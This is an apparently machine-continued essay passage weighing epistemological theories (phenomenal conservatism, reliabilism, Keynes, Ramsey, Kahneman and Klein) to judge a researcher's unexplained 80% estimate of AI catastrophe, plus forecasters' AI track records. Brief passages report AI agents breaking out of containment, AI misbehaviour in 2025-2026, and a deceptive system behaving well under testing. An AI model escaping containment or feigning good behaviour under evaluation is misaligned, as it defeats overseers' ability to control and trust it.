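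Even sympathetic philosophers doubt the self-defeat argument. Tucker, in *Seemings and Justification*, accepts phenomenal conservatism but disowns this defence of it, and Moretti finds it weak. He also reports a restriction from the philosopher Peter Markie, who thinks a seeming justifies a belief only if it comes from a certain kind of know-how. If Markie is right, the researcher can't avoid the question of skill by appealing to how things seem to her.

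The philosopher Matthew McGrath gives a simpler argument for the principle. If something seems true and you have no reason to doubt it, disbelieving it would be unreasonable, and so would suspending judgment, which leaves only belief. Tucker replies that perhaps no attitude is reasonable. Someone whose ultimate aim is to eat every rock he finds would be inconsistent if he left one uneaten, but eating it would hardly be rational either. McGrath's argument is also less useful for probabilities, because it is about a choice among three attitudes, while the researcher has to choose a number between 0 and 1.

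### A walnut tree and an angry face

Markie also imagines someone who looks at a walnut tree and, because of a brain malfunction, has the impression that it was planted on 24 April 1914. Under Huemer's principle, this person seems to have some justification for believing the date. The philosopher Michael Tooley describes a case in which it just seems to someone that a certain religion is true and that he should kill everyone who rejects it.

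Huemer replies in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that any normal adult would have defeaters, meaning knowledge that undermines the justification for such beliefs. We know that people can't tell when a tree was planted by looking at it, and that there are many conflicting religions. He thinks our reactions to the examples are unreliable because we can hardly imagine someone who lacks this knowledge. He adds that having some justification for a belief may not be enough to act on it, and that a belief with very serious consequences may call for stronger justification and more investigation.

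This reply makes the principle less useful to the researcher, because she is a normal adult too. She knows that people have often felt sure the world was about to end, and that confident forecasts about technology often fail. These facts give her reason to doubt her feeling, though they don't show that it is worthless.

BonJour thinks everyone needs an independent reason to believe their seemings are reliable. Without one, he argues, a person would have to regard it as an accident if a belief based on a seeming turned out true. Huemer objects that if every source of justification needs a second one to support it, the second needs a third, and so on without end, so nobody is ever justified in believing anything.

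He also says that he can satisfy a milder form of the demand. In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*, he observes that it seems to him that there is a table in front of him, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that he exists, and that all of this is true. But those are easy cases. Being right about tables and sums gives the researcher little reason to trust her impression of how the next 75 years will go. (A reliabilist would ask whether her impressions are in fact reliable, whether or not she can show it.)

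The most important objection for AI is that a seeming can have a bad source. The philosopher Susanna Siegel describes Jill, who believes for no good reason that Jack is angry. When Jack walks in, this belief makes his face look angry to her, though it would look normal to anyone else. If Jill doesn't know what caused this impression, Huemer's principle lets her use the impression to support the belief that produced it. Fear and desire can affect impressions too. In Tucker's example, a yellow object seems to be gold to Wishful Willy because he wants it to be.

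Something similar could have happened to the researcher. Suppose she read one frightening essay at 20 and became convinced that AI would kill everyone. Since then, every alignment proposal has looked hopeless to her at first glance, and she now counts ten years of these first impressions as evidence.

Prior beliefs can also improve an impression. Tucker's example is the tuatara, a reptile that looks like a lizard but isn't one. An expert's background knowledge makes the animal look like a tuatara to her, and she is right to trust that impression. To know whether her early conviction improved or distorted her own impression, the researcher would have to find out whether that conviction had good grounds.

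In *Evidence Is Seemings*, Huemer accepts that an impression with a bad cause can justify a belief. Suppose you lie in your diary that you stroked a black cat today. Ten years later, having forgotten the lie, you read the entry and believe it. Your belief is justified because it fits the evidence you now have, and Huemer thinks the same is true of a belief based on an impression whose bad cause you have forgotten. Other defenders say that people like Willy are at fault for having the impression, but that it still gives them some justification.

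If Huemer is right, the researcher may be justified even if her probability is badly wrong. The diary is also no use as evidence to someone who knows the writer used to lie in it. Similarly, once the researcher suspects that an old fear is influencing her intuition, she has a reason to doubt that the intuition supports her estimate (an undercutting defeater), and her colleague may have one before she does.

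### A seeming or a forgotten conclusion

When the researcher says "it seems to me that advanced AI will probably kill everyone", she may be reporting a conclusion she reached years ago by steps she has forgotten. It is hard to believe that anyone could just see that this is true, the way we see that a square can't have five sides.

A forgotten argument can still support a belief. Huemer thinks that people need evidence to acquire a belief but not to keep it, as long as their memory works normally and they haven't found evidence against the belief. But if someone first reached an 80% probability of catastrophe through a bad argument, forgetting the argument won't make the number more accurate. The economist John Maynard Keynes also warned that we can't always tell remembered knowledge from mere habit or an irrational association of ideas (*A Treatise on Probability*, 1921, chapter "Probability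 in Relation to the Theory of Knowledge").

If her feeling that catastrophe is likely comes from arguments she still remembers, she has already counted those arguments in her 40%. Treating the feeling as new evidence would count them twice.

Tucker discusses this objection using a rumour of free pizza. Suppose Bill tells you about the pizza, and then someone else does. If you reasonably think the two reports are independent, you can reasonably become more confident, even if the second person only heard it from Bill. Once you learn that the reports aren't independent, the second one adds nothing. The researcher has spent ten years with the arguments for catastrophe, so she has reason to suspect that her feeling depends on them. She could look for signs of this by studying the best objection to one of the arguments. If catastrophe then feels less likely, at least part of her feeling came from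 that argument.

### From "some justification" to 80%

Suppose someone's feeling that AI will cause a catastrophe is a real seeming, independent of her stated reasons, and she has no defeaters for it. Huemer's principle then implies that she has some justification beyond those reasons, but leaves the amount open. If her feeling is 1.2 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one, it raises a probability of 40% to about 44%. If it is six times as likely, it raises the same probability to 80%.

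Smithies describes a version of the theory on which stronger seemings give more justification. Even on this version, the strength of a seeming doesn't determine which probability it supports, because a strong seeming can be about a modest probability. It may seem completely obvious to someone that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Her feeling that catastrophe is "probable" may be just as strong, but it would support 55% as well as 80%.

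It may seem to a man who is equally well informed that AI will probably turn out fine. Under phenomenal conservatism, both can be justified before they meet, since each has a different seeming. After they compare notes, each learns that an informed person can have a strong but misleading seeming. If neither has any reason to think their own is more reliable, and his favours safety as strongly as hers favours catastrophe, the factors of six and one-sixth cancel, and she would be back at 40% unless she can show that she is the better judge.

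### Whether anyone perceives probabilities

Keynes held that probability is a logical relation between a conclusion and the evidence for it, and that people can sometimes perceive this relation directly. Someone who perceives that the evidence supports a conclusion to a certain degree is then rational to believe the conclusion to that degree.

Keynes thought that nobody can do without this kind of perception. Even when someone sets out an argument in small steps, they must still see at each step that the premises support the conclusion. He concluded that "logic can never be made purely mechanical". This is a good reply to anyone who accepts the colleague's 40% as reasoning and dismisses the 80% as intuition. The colleague gives three reasons for expecting catastrophe but has no formula that turns them into 40%.

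Keynes also thought that some people have more logical intuition than others, which would explain how a researcher could see a connection that her colleagues miss. He thought there may also be some relations of probability that no one can perceive.

But he gives intuition less support than Huemer does. He thought a belief in a probability must come from evidence, not from direct contemplation alone. He allowed that people often pass from evidence to a conclusion without being able to say what connection they perceived, and called the result "uncompleted knowledge". He didn't count the belief as rational if the connection wasn't real, whereas Huemer thinks a false impression can still justify a belief.

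The philosopher Frank Ramsey rejected Keynes's logical relations. In a 1926 essay, he wrote, "I do not perceive them", and said that only an argument could persuade him they existed. He suspected that other people didn't perceive them either, because they agreed so little about which relation held between any two propositions. He thought nobody would claim to be sure of the relation even between propositions as simple as "this is red" and "that is blue".

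Patrick Suppes notes in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* that Ramsey's argument against Keynes is psychological, and that hardly anyone now defends Keynes's kind of view. Ramsey's failure to perceive the probability relations proves little, since Keynes could say that Ramsey lacked the ability. Disagreement among people is harder for Keynes to explain. He could answer that they have different evidence, but the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament still disagreed widely after months of exchanging arguments, so if some of them were perceiving the right probability, most of the others weren't.

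Ramsey thought that probability concerns degrees of belief. *Keynes on Ramsey on Probability* (2014) quotes Keynes later acknowledging that Ramsey had shown the mathematics of probability to be simply a set of rules for keeping a person's degrees of belief consistent. On this view, the researcher can have a credence of 80% without perceiving anything, but the rules would equally have allowed her 8%. Ramsey looked for further guidance in mental habits that tend to lead to the truth, which brings back the question of how reliable her habits are.

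### An exact figure or a range

Keynes thought that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that in many cases we can't even say which of two probabilities is greater. Ramsey (1922), reviewing his book, thought Keynes had exaggerated this difficulty. He compared him to a surveyor who can't see the top of a mountain because of mist and concludes that it has a "non-numerical height". The mountain has an exact height whether or not the surveyor can measure it. But even if Ramsey is right and the evidence supports an exact probability, the researcher may be unable to perceive it.

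Huemer's theory suggests that an intuition can't justify a precise probability of catastrophe. When a critic raised the case of two lines that look exactly equal, Huemer replied in *Evidence Is Seemings* that lines only ever look about equal, because human eyesight can't detect very small differences. Intuition about probability is surely no more precise than eyesight. Catastrophe may seem much more likely than not, but it can hardly seem 80% likely rather than 78%.

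A range is more plausible, and the researcher could look for hers by imagining urns of 100 balls, some of them red. Suppose catastrophe clearly seems more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn with 60 red balls, and clearly less likely than from an urn with 90, but she can't tell how it compares with urns in between. Her intuition then supports "60% to 90%", and 80% is a convenient figure inside that range. This is still a strong claim, because moving from 40% into that range requires her feeling to be between about 2 and 13 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one.

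People who find AI catastrophe far-fetched have more trouble with this method. Most of them probably couldn't feel any difference between a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance, although the first is a hundred times larger.

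## Whether a forecaster must know why their judgment is good

Under phenomenal conservatism, the researcher may trust her feeling about AI, whatever its source, until she finds a reason not to. Reliabilists think the source matters a great deal, but they don't require her to know what it is. If her sense of how alignment proposals fail comes from a process that usually gets such things right, they think it can justify her belief even though she can't explain it to her colleague or herself.

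### What counts as inside the mind

Internalists hold that only what is inside the believer's mind can justify a belief, but they disagree about what counts. BonJour's definition, quoted in Hauptli's *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (2013), requires everything needed for justification to be "cognitively accessible" to the believer. A broader version counts all of her mental states, including those she can't become aware of.

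Suppose impressions of 50 failed proposals, stored in the researcher's mind, shape her reaction to a new one, although she can't recall any of those proposals. Under the broader version, these impressions could help justify her judgment, but under BonJour's they can't until she can bring them to mind. Neither version requires her to put her grounds into words, since people can be aware of things they can't describe, such as a friend's face.

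Externalists think that facts outside the mind can help justify a belief too, and reliabilism is the best-known externalist theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument against all such theories. Suppose the researcher has one hunch about AI and another about a coming war, and they seem equally trustworthy to her. If only the AI hunch has a reliable source, externalists will say she should accept only that one. But she would then be treating the hunches differently for no reason she can see, which looks irrational. A reliabilist can reply that people don't always know which of their beliefs are justified.

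### Goldman's argument

The standard statement of reliabilism is Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman first considered theories that ignore how a belief came about. An admirer of President Nixon might have been psychologically unable to doubt him during Watergate, but this would not have justified the admirer's trust. Someone who believes a complicated mathematical truth because of a muddled argument is also unjustified, even though the belief could not possibly be false. Goldman concluded that justification depends on what causes and sustains a belief.

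Goldman then noted that people usually count a belief as justified if it comes from perception, memory, introspection or good reasoning, and as unjustified if it comes from wishful thinking, emotional attachment, hasty generalisation or "mere hunch or guesswork". The good sources mostly produce true beliefs and the bad ones often produce false beliefs, so he proposed that reliability makes the difference. This also explains why justification comes in degrees. A good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards justifies the belief that it is a goat more than a distant glimpse does, because people who only glimpse things are wrong more often.

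Goldman's theory can accommodate a forecaster who can't state her grounds, because he doesn't assume that a justified person can give an argument or even knows that she is justified. He mentions people with exceptional mental abilities who can't report the computations they perform. Like Huemer, he thinks a belief can stay justified after the believer has forgotten the good evidence she first had for it.

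But Goldman is stricter than Huemer about beliefs whose bad origins the believer has forgotten. If the researcher's conviction comes from one frightening essay that gave her no good reason for it, Goldman would count this against the conviction even if she has forgotten the essay.

The researcher also can't assume that her sense is one of the good sources, since Goldman lists hunches among the bad ones. Her sense presumably starts from beliefs she already has, such as beliefs about what AI companies will do. Goldman requires only that such a process usually produce true beliefs when it starts from true ones, but he also requires the starting beliefs to be justified. Even an excellent feel for how proposals fail won't justify her 80% if she combines it with careless assumptions about companies.

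### Norman and Mr Truetemp

BonJour objected to simple reliabilism with the case of Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who sometimes has hunches about where the president of the United States is. Norman pays little attention to the news, has never checked a hunch and has no idea how he gets them. Under simple reliabilism, his beliefs are justified, but BonJour thinks he is irrational to accept them. Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, quotes a later version in which BonJour says that, as far as a clairvoyant called Amanda can tell, her beliefs are no different from "a stray hunch or arbitrary conviction". BonJour takes such cases to show that reliability isn't enough for justification, and that believers also need some reason of their own to think they are right.

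The philosopher Keith Lehrer's case, quoted in *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue*, doesn't involve the paranormal. A surgeon puts a tiny, accurate thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head without his knowledge, which makes him think of the correct temperature. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but accepts the thoughts without ever checking a thermometer. One day he thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says Truetemp doesn't know the temperature because, although his information is correct, he doesn't know that it is.

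Some reliabilists accept that Norman and Truetemp are justified. Others use a condition that Goldman added in 1979 to handle the case of Jones, whose parents tell him, falsely, that almost all his memories of being seven are mistaken. Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents, but he keeps believing the memories, which are accurate. Goldman thinks Jones is unjustified, because he would stop believing the memories if he made proper use of evidence he already has. Similarly, Norman knows that people generally can't sense where a president is, and this should make him suspicious of his hunches.

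BonJour doubts that reliabilists can add this condition so easily. He asks why people shouldn't be equally suspicious of their eyes if reliability is all that justifies trusting them. He also asks why a reason the believer has should be able to remove her justification when she needed no such reason to be justified.

Goldman's condition requires the researcher to think through what she already knows, including how often confident forecasts fail and how her worried colleagues may have influenced her. She doesn't need to gather new evidence. If properly thinking through what she knows would lower her credence, her 80% is unjustified, even if her sense is excellent.

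According to Nagel, Goldman suggested in the 1990s that people react badly to these cases because they judge a belief by comparing its source with familiar good and bad ones. Clairvoyance and implanted thermometers match no familiar good source, so people hesitate, even though on Goldman's view reliability is what matters. Nagel replies that this explains the lack of a reaction better than a negative one.

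She thinks the two believers are less reliable than they look. People usually ask where a thought came from when it is odd or a lot depends on it, and this checking works only if they have something relevant in mind to check. When a thought occurs to Truetemp, he has nothing of the kind and accepts it anyway, which is generally a bad way to form beliefs. An internalist could answer that Truetemp does this only with temperature thoughts, where it never leads him wrong.

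Nagel's point applies to the researcher because AI catastrophe is unfamiliar and extremely serious, and she has thought hard about her probability. Even if her first feeling is reliable, she needs a reliable way of deciding whether to endorse it. Unlike Truetemp's thoughts, which Lehrer stipulates are correct, her feelings about AI may be wrong.

*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* points to another difference between Truetemp and a skilled person. An archer becomes skilled through long practice and instruction, while Truetemp has done nothing to acquire his ability and shows no curiosity about it. The researcher has practised for ten years, but on alignment proposals, not forecasts of catastrophe.

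Philosophers have not settled on a reply. Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties*, argues that Lehrer leaves out so much about Truetemp's situation that readers fill in the gaps wrongly. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) finds several recent replies unsuccessful and proposes a new account of how reasons for doubt remove justification.

### Three forecasters who say 80%

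Three hypothetical people each give an 80% probability of AI catastrophe and can't explain why. Ana has a gift for judging where new technology will lead, but nobody, including her, has any evidence of this. Ben has forecast hundreds of elections, wars and AI releases, and knows his results were good. Carla has no record, and nobody knows whether she has any talent for forecasting.

| Forecaster | Under simple reliabilism | Under BonJour's internalism |
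|---|---|---|
| Ana | Justified | Justified only as far as the reasons available to her go |
| Ben | Justified if his 80% comes from a process that is also reliable on this question | Justified if he has good reason to think his record carries over |
| Carla | Depends on a fact nobody knows | Justified only as far as the reasons available to her go |

Ben's case shows that even an internalist needn't require a forecaster to know why his judgment is good. The forecaster needs a reason to think it is good, and a relevant record could provide one. The two theories largely agree about Ben, but it is still unclear whether his success with elections and AI releases is evidence that he can forecast catastrophe. He might also have been lucky. Nagel stresses that a run of true beliefs doesn't prove the process behind them is reliable, since a reliable process must tend towards the truth and not just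 happen to reach it.

The theories differ most on Ana. She has no more evidence of her talent than Carla has, and neither could tell by introspection which of them is gifted. If reliabilists add Goldman's condition, they too may judge Ana unjustified, because she also knows how often confident forecasts fail. Under both theories, anyone who ignores strong reasons to distrust a hunch would then also be unjustified in relying on it.

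*Externalism and Conditional Reasons* examines BonJour's complaint that externalists can offer only conditional reasons. Carla can say that her 80% is justified if her judgment is reliable, but she can't say whether it is reliable. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, thinks BonJour's arguments depend on a doubtful idea of what rationality requires. Still, Carla has to decide what number to give, and she can't base that decision on a fact she has no access to. Someone studying her is better placed to judge her reliability, because they could test her on other questions.

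Reliabilism can also count against a forecaster who explains all their reasoning. The researcher's colleague derives his 40% from reasons that anyone can examine. If careful people who reason this way about new technology usually reach badly wrong probabilities, his 40% is unjustified under simple reliabilism, however well he has argued for it. Many philosophers find this kind of verdict too harsh. Graham (2014), in *Against Inferential Reliabilism*, lists a more extreme case among the three main objections to reliabilism. In it, a demon deceives people's senses so that even their most careful reasoning leads them to false beliefs, yet they seem as justified as we are.

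### What makes 80% reliable

Goldman wrote about beliefs, which are true or false. Tang points out in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* that credences in general are neither, so a reliabilist can't simply count how many of a forecaster's credences are true.

In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, Dunn (2014) argues that how close credences come to the truth is not a good test of reliability. Someone who says 50% before every toss of a fair coin has the probability exactly right, but is never close to the outcome and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who says 90% about things that happen 95% of the time is slightly wrong about the probability, but gets a much better score, 0.05, because the questions are easier.

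Dunn develops an alternative, which he traces to Ramsey, in which a process is reliable if the credences it produces are well calibrated. Tang's version instead considers how strongly a person's grounds indicate the outcome. *What is justified credence?* (2017) argues that, correctly understood, the two accounts count exactly the same credences as justified.

Under Tang's approach, the researcher's move from 40% to 80% is justified if her sense really warrants multiplying her odds by six, whether or not she can show this. An internalist would want her to have some reason to believe that it does.

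We can't choose between her and her colleague on calibration alone. Suppose they both forecast the same 100 events, of which 40 happen. He says 40% every time. She says 80% for 50 of the events, including all 40 that happen, and 0% for the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are far more useful. Someone who gave every chick a 50% chance of being male would also be well calibrated, but those forecasts wouldn't help a hatchery separate males from females. So if calibration is enough for justification, two people can be justified in holding very different credences about the same event.

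### Which process produced the number

Only a repeatable process can have a success rate, and every judgment is an instance of many such processes. Reliabilists must say which process's success rate determines whether the judgment is justified. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and recognises a maple tree. She has used her eyesight, classified a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identified a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). People who try to identify trees behind solid obstructions are usually wrong, since most solid obstructions aren't transparent.

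The researcher's 80% raises the same problem. Suppose that she has said 80% about 200 other events, and that someone has checked what happened. These invented figures show how much the description could matter:

| Description of the process | Times she said 80% | Times the event happened |
|---|---|---|
| Her intuition about anything | 200 | 156 (78%) |
| Her intuition about technology | 60 | 36 (60%) |
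| Her intuition about AI | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| Her intuition that something unprecedented will happen | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Her intuition that AI will cause permanent catastrophe | 0 | No cases |

Her 80% judgment about catastrophe fits all five descriptions, but she is well calibrated on the first and very poorly calibrated on the fourth. Pooling her judgments with other people's intuitions about AI could give yet another rate.

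Conee and Feldman say that a solution to the generality problem must follow a general principle, give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and still base justification on reliability. Otherwise a reliabilist can decide that a belief is justified and then pick whichever description of the process behind it has a high success rate. They compare this to explaining the result of every horse race by saying that "the suitable type" of horse won.

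Goldman, who noticed the problem in 1979, tentatively suggested counting only processes that can work on any subject. The researcher's process would then be "her intuition about anything", which has a good record. But this rule would also treat a chess master's feel for chess positions and his feel for racehorses as one process, even though he may be good only at chess.

Another approach is to ask psychologists which process was at work in her mind. Conee and Feldman answer that several descriptions of the process will still be correct. Someone who boils a pot of water at sea level is boiling water at that pressure, boiling water, and boiling a liquid. Psychology could still help narrow the choice. If the researcher's feeling about catastrophe responds to the same features as her verdicts on alignment proposals, her record on proposals is more relevant than her record on elections.

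Choosing the narrowest description of the process doesn't work either. Conee and Feldman imagine a man who identifies elms by numerology. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six and gets nine, which he considers the magic number for elms. Only elms have leaves with exactly those notches, so a process that goes from that exact leaf pattern to "elm" is always right, even though his reasoning is nonsense. For AI catastrophe, the narrowest description covers a single case, so the success rate will be 100% or 0% and a forecast of 80% could never match it.

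Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". But internalists don't escape the problem entirely. Bishop argues that some version of it affects every plausible theory of justification, because it arises whenever people reflect on how reliable their own judgment is. When Ben cites his record as a reason to trust himself, he must decide whether to count all his forecasts or only those about AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky faced much the same choice when they argued about reference classes.

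These theories don't determine one correct description for a single unprecedented event. This matters less if all the reasonable descriptions lead to the same conclusion, for instance if the researcher turned out to be badly calibrated on technology, on AI and in general. Conee and Feldman themselves require a solution only where there are definite facts about whether a belief is justified. If the reasonable descriptions lead to conclusions as different as those in the table, there may be no definite fact about whether her 80% is justified.

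Even the right description of a process might not tell us how well it works under new conditions. Conee and Feldman borrow William Alston's definition, under which a process is reliable if it mostly produces true beliefs in the sorts of situations people typically encounter. Suppose Truetemp's device is accurate in any weather but has never been near a furnace. If he walks into a steelworks and the device makes him think the furnace is at 300 degrees, his belief comes from a reliable process by Alston's definition, but a steelworker would be foolish to rely on it. A forecaster with an excellent record on ordinary questions may be in the same position when she makes forecasts about superintelligent AI.

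## When unexplained judgment can be trusted, and the record on AI

An unexplained judgment can be reliable in one setting and worthless in another. The best-known account of the difference comes from two psychologists who expected to disagree about it. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying experts with good hunches, while Daniel Kahneman, who led the textbook team that took eight years, had mostly studied bad hunches. After several years of discussion, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) that they agreed on when to trust a professional's intuition.

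### Firefighters, nurses and political experts

Both men think that skilled intuition is a kind of recognition. Something in the situation calls up a pattern from memory, and the pattern supplies the answer. This works only if the situation contains cues that regularly go with the outcome, and if the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. The person needn't know what the cues are.

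The commanders of firefighting crews usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. Klein had expected them to choose between two. A building tends to show signs before it collapses, and the commander soon finds out whether it does. Chess masters recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which they learn over about ten years of serious play.

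Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and worked out the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and wrote a course on them.

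Political experts did much worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that their long-range forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the unpredictability of long-range political events rather than to a failing in the experts. They point out that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and suggest that nobody could have known how.

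Uncertainty alone doesn't prevent skill. Poker players can't know the next card, but they can learn which bets pay off over many hands. So the fact that nobody knows what AI will do isn't enough to rule out skilled judgment about it.

Feeling sure doesn't make a forecaster's judgment more trustworthy either. In the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt he could predict performance. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, whatever its quality, so weak, redundant evidence can make people very confident. A researcher who has read the same argument in fifty essays may therefore feel more confident than the argument warrants.

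### Catastrophe and the two conditions

Some features of AI systems, or of the companies that build them, may regularly lead to catastrophe, but nobody has seen this happen. The outcome also depends on the kind of political decisions that Tetlock's experts forecast poorly. The researcher who says 80% has had no feedback on forecasts of catastrophe. Kahneman and Klein argue that without a chance to learn the cues, a correct intuition must be due to luck.

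The researcher could answer that she has imagined hundreds of ways for AI to escape control. Kahneman and Klein count imagined fires as part of a commander's experience. But a commander has also been to real fires, which show him what he has imagined wrongly.

This is a strong argument against treating the researcher's feeling about catastrophe as trained recognition. It doesn't affect the stated reasons behind her 40%, which have to be judged as arguments. She may still be skilled at nearby tasks where she gets feedback, such as predicting which experiments will fail.

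The behaviour of today's AI also provides some feedback. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems. Both have now happened. People who thought such events were absurd should change their minds, but the researcher and her colleague both expected AI to misbehave. Suppose the colleague thinks that misbehaviour like that of 2025 and 2026 was 90% likely in a world headed for catastrophe and 60% likely in a safe one. Seeing it should then raise his probability of catastrophe from 40% to 50%. If he thinks it was 90% likely in both, his probability shouldn't change.

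Good behaviour is even harder to interpret, since a deceptive system would behave well under testing too. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments where people learn the wrong lessons from feedback. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. AI developers could fool themselves similarly if they train a model until it stops misbehaving in tests and then conclude that it is safe. A pessimist who takes misbehaviour as confirmation and good behaviour as deception isn't learning from feedback either.

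### What the Olympiad bet tested

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked much sooner. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano looked for a disagreement that later events would settle. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more.

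In a July 2025 statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. According to a comment under his post, Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so under Christiano's rule Yudkowsky gained "1 bit of epistemic credit", which doubles the odds that his view is the better one. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because the two had given that outcome similar probabilities, 92% and 84%. But Yudkowsky had also thought gold unlikely, at odds of about five to one against.

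Even a doubling may be too much. Christiano had warned that the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and had little to do with deep facts about intelligence. When a reader objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question, Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. Another commenter believed that most people in deep learning would have given a probability higher than 16%. If so, Yudkowsky's win isn't evidence that he understands something they don't.

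Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth. Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that OpenAI's model couldn't solve the sixth problem, so its medal doesn't count against that forecast.

### Garfinkel's review of Yudkowsky

In 2022, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, looked further back in Yudkowsky's record. He thought Yudkowsky had made a dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career. When he was young, for example, Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade or so. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk deserve no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

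Garfinkel later conceded that he had picked the examples that came to mind first and, although he had called them cherry-picked, should have explained how he found them. He had also done little to weigh them against the fact that Yudkowsky has probably thought about the subject for longer than anyone else. In hindsight, he would have qualified or dropped an example about Yudkowsky's use of expected utility theory. But he still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions.

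A list of misses can't show how well calibrated someone is, because it leaves out how many predictions they made and how sure they were of each. Admirers' lists that include only Yudkowsky's successes have the same problem.

Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2021, objected that having important new ideas is different from giving accurate probabilities. He thought that anyone who develops such ideas will have a mixed record, and that many people with better records have never made a big claim. He would defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's, but mainly in deciding which ideas to take seriously. He also thought there was a good case that Yudkowsky is overconfident.

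Garfinkel accepted the distinction, but replied that people already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether it was 5% or 99%. Ngo's defence offers Yudkowsky little help on that question, because a person can be the first to see a danger and still judge its size poorly. Garfinkel even saw a reason to be extra cautious about pioneers, since people can reach a conclusion early by being surer than the evidence allows.

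Ngo also warned that comparing track records favours people who take other people's opinions into account in the probabilities they publish. Someone who publishes an independent impression will look more extreme and be wrong more often, even if the impression is useful to others.

### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts partly on an explicit mathematical model. One of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, had asked people to stop saying "outside view". In April 2026, he moved his median date for AI that companies would value above all their human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

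Less than three months later, they had to revise their forecasts sharply. METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029.

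This case is awkward for the view that explicit reasoning is always safer, because someone with only a vague feeling that AI would speed up faster might have done better than the detailed, public model. But the forecasters could look for the faulty part of the model afterward, which they couldn't have done with a vague feeling. They listed some candidates but reached no firm conclusion.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revised his forecast in the same month, without a formal model of his own. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects it by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He was struck by how fast AI had gone from barely solving school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics,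 in 88 hours. He also cites METR's findings, so his revision is not independent of the AI Futures Project's.

The new dates may also be wrong. So far, well-informed people have underestimated the pace of AI in 2026, which is a point in favour of those who expected it to be fast.

### Timing and danger

Many of the people who expected fast AI progress also expect catastrophe, but good judgment about progress may not carry over to catastrophe. Kahneman and Klein think that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, which they call "fractionated expertise". Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill ends, and success at one task can make someone overconfident about another.

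People who forecast the timing of AI have trends to extrapolate and get new results every few months. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject forecasts of extinction as a basis for policy, accept that success in predicting AI milestones is evidence that someone will predict later ones well. But whether powerful AI will be dangerous depends on other things, such as its goals and whether people can correct it.

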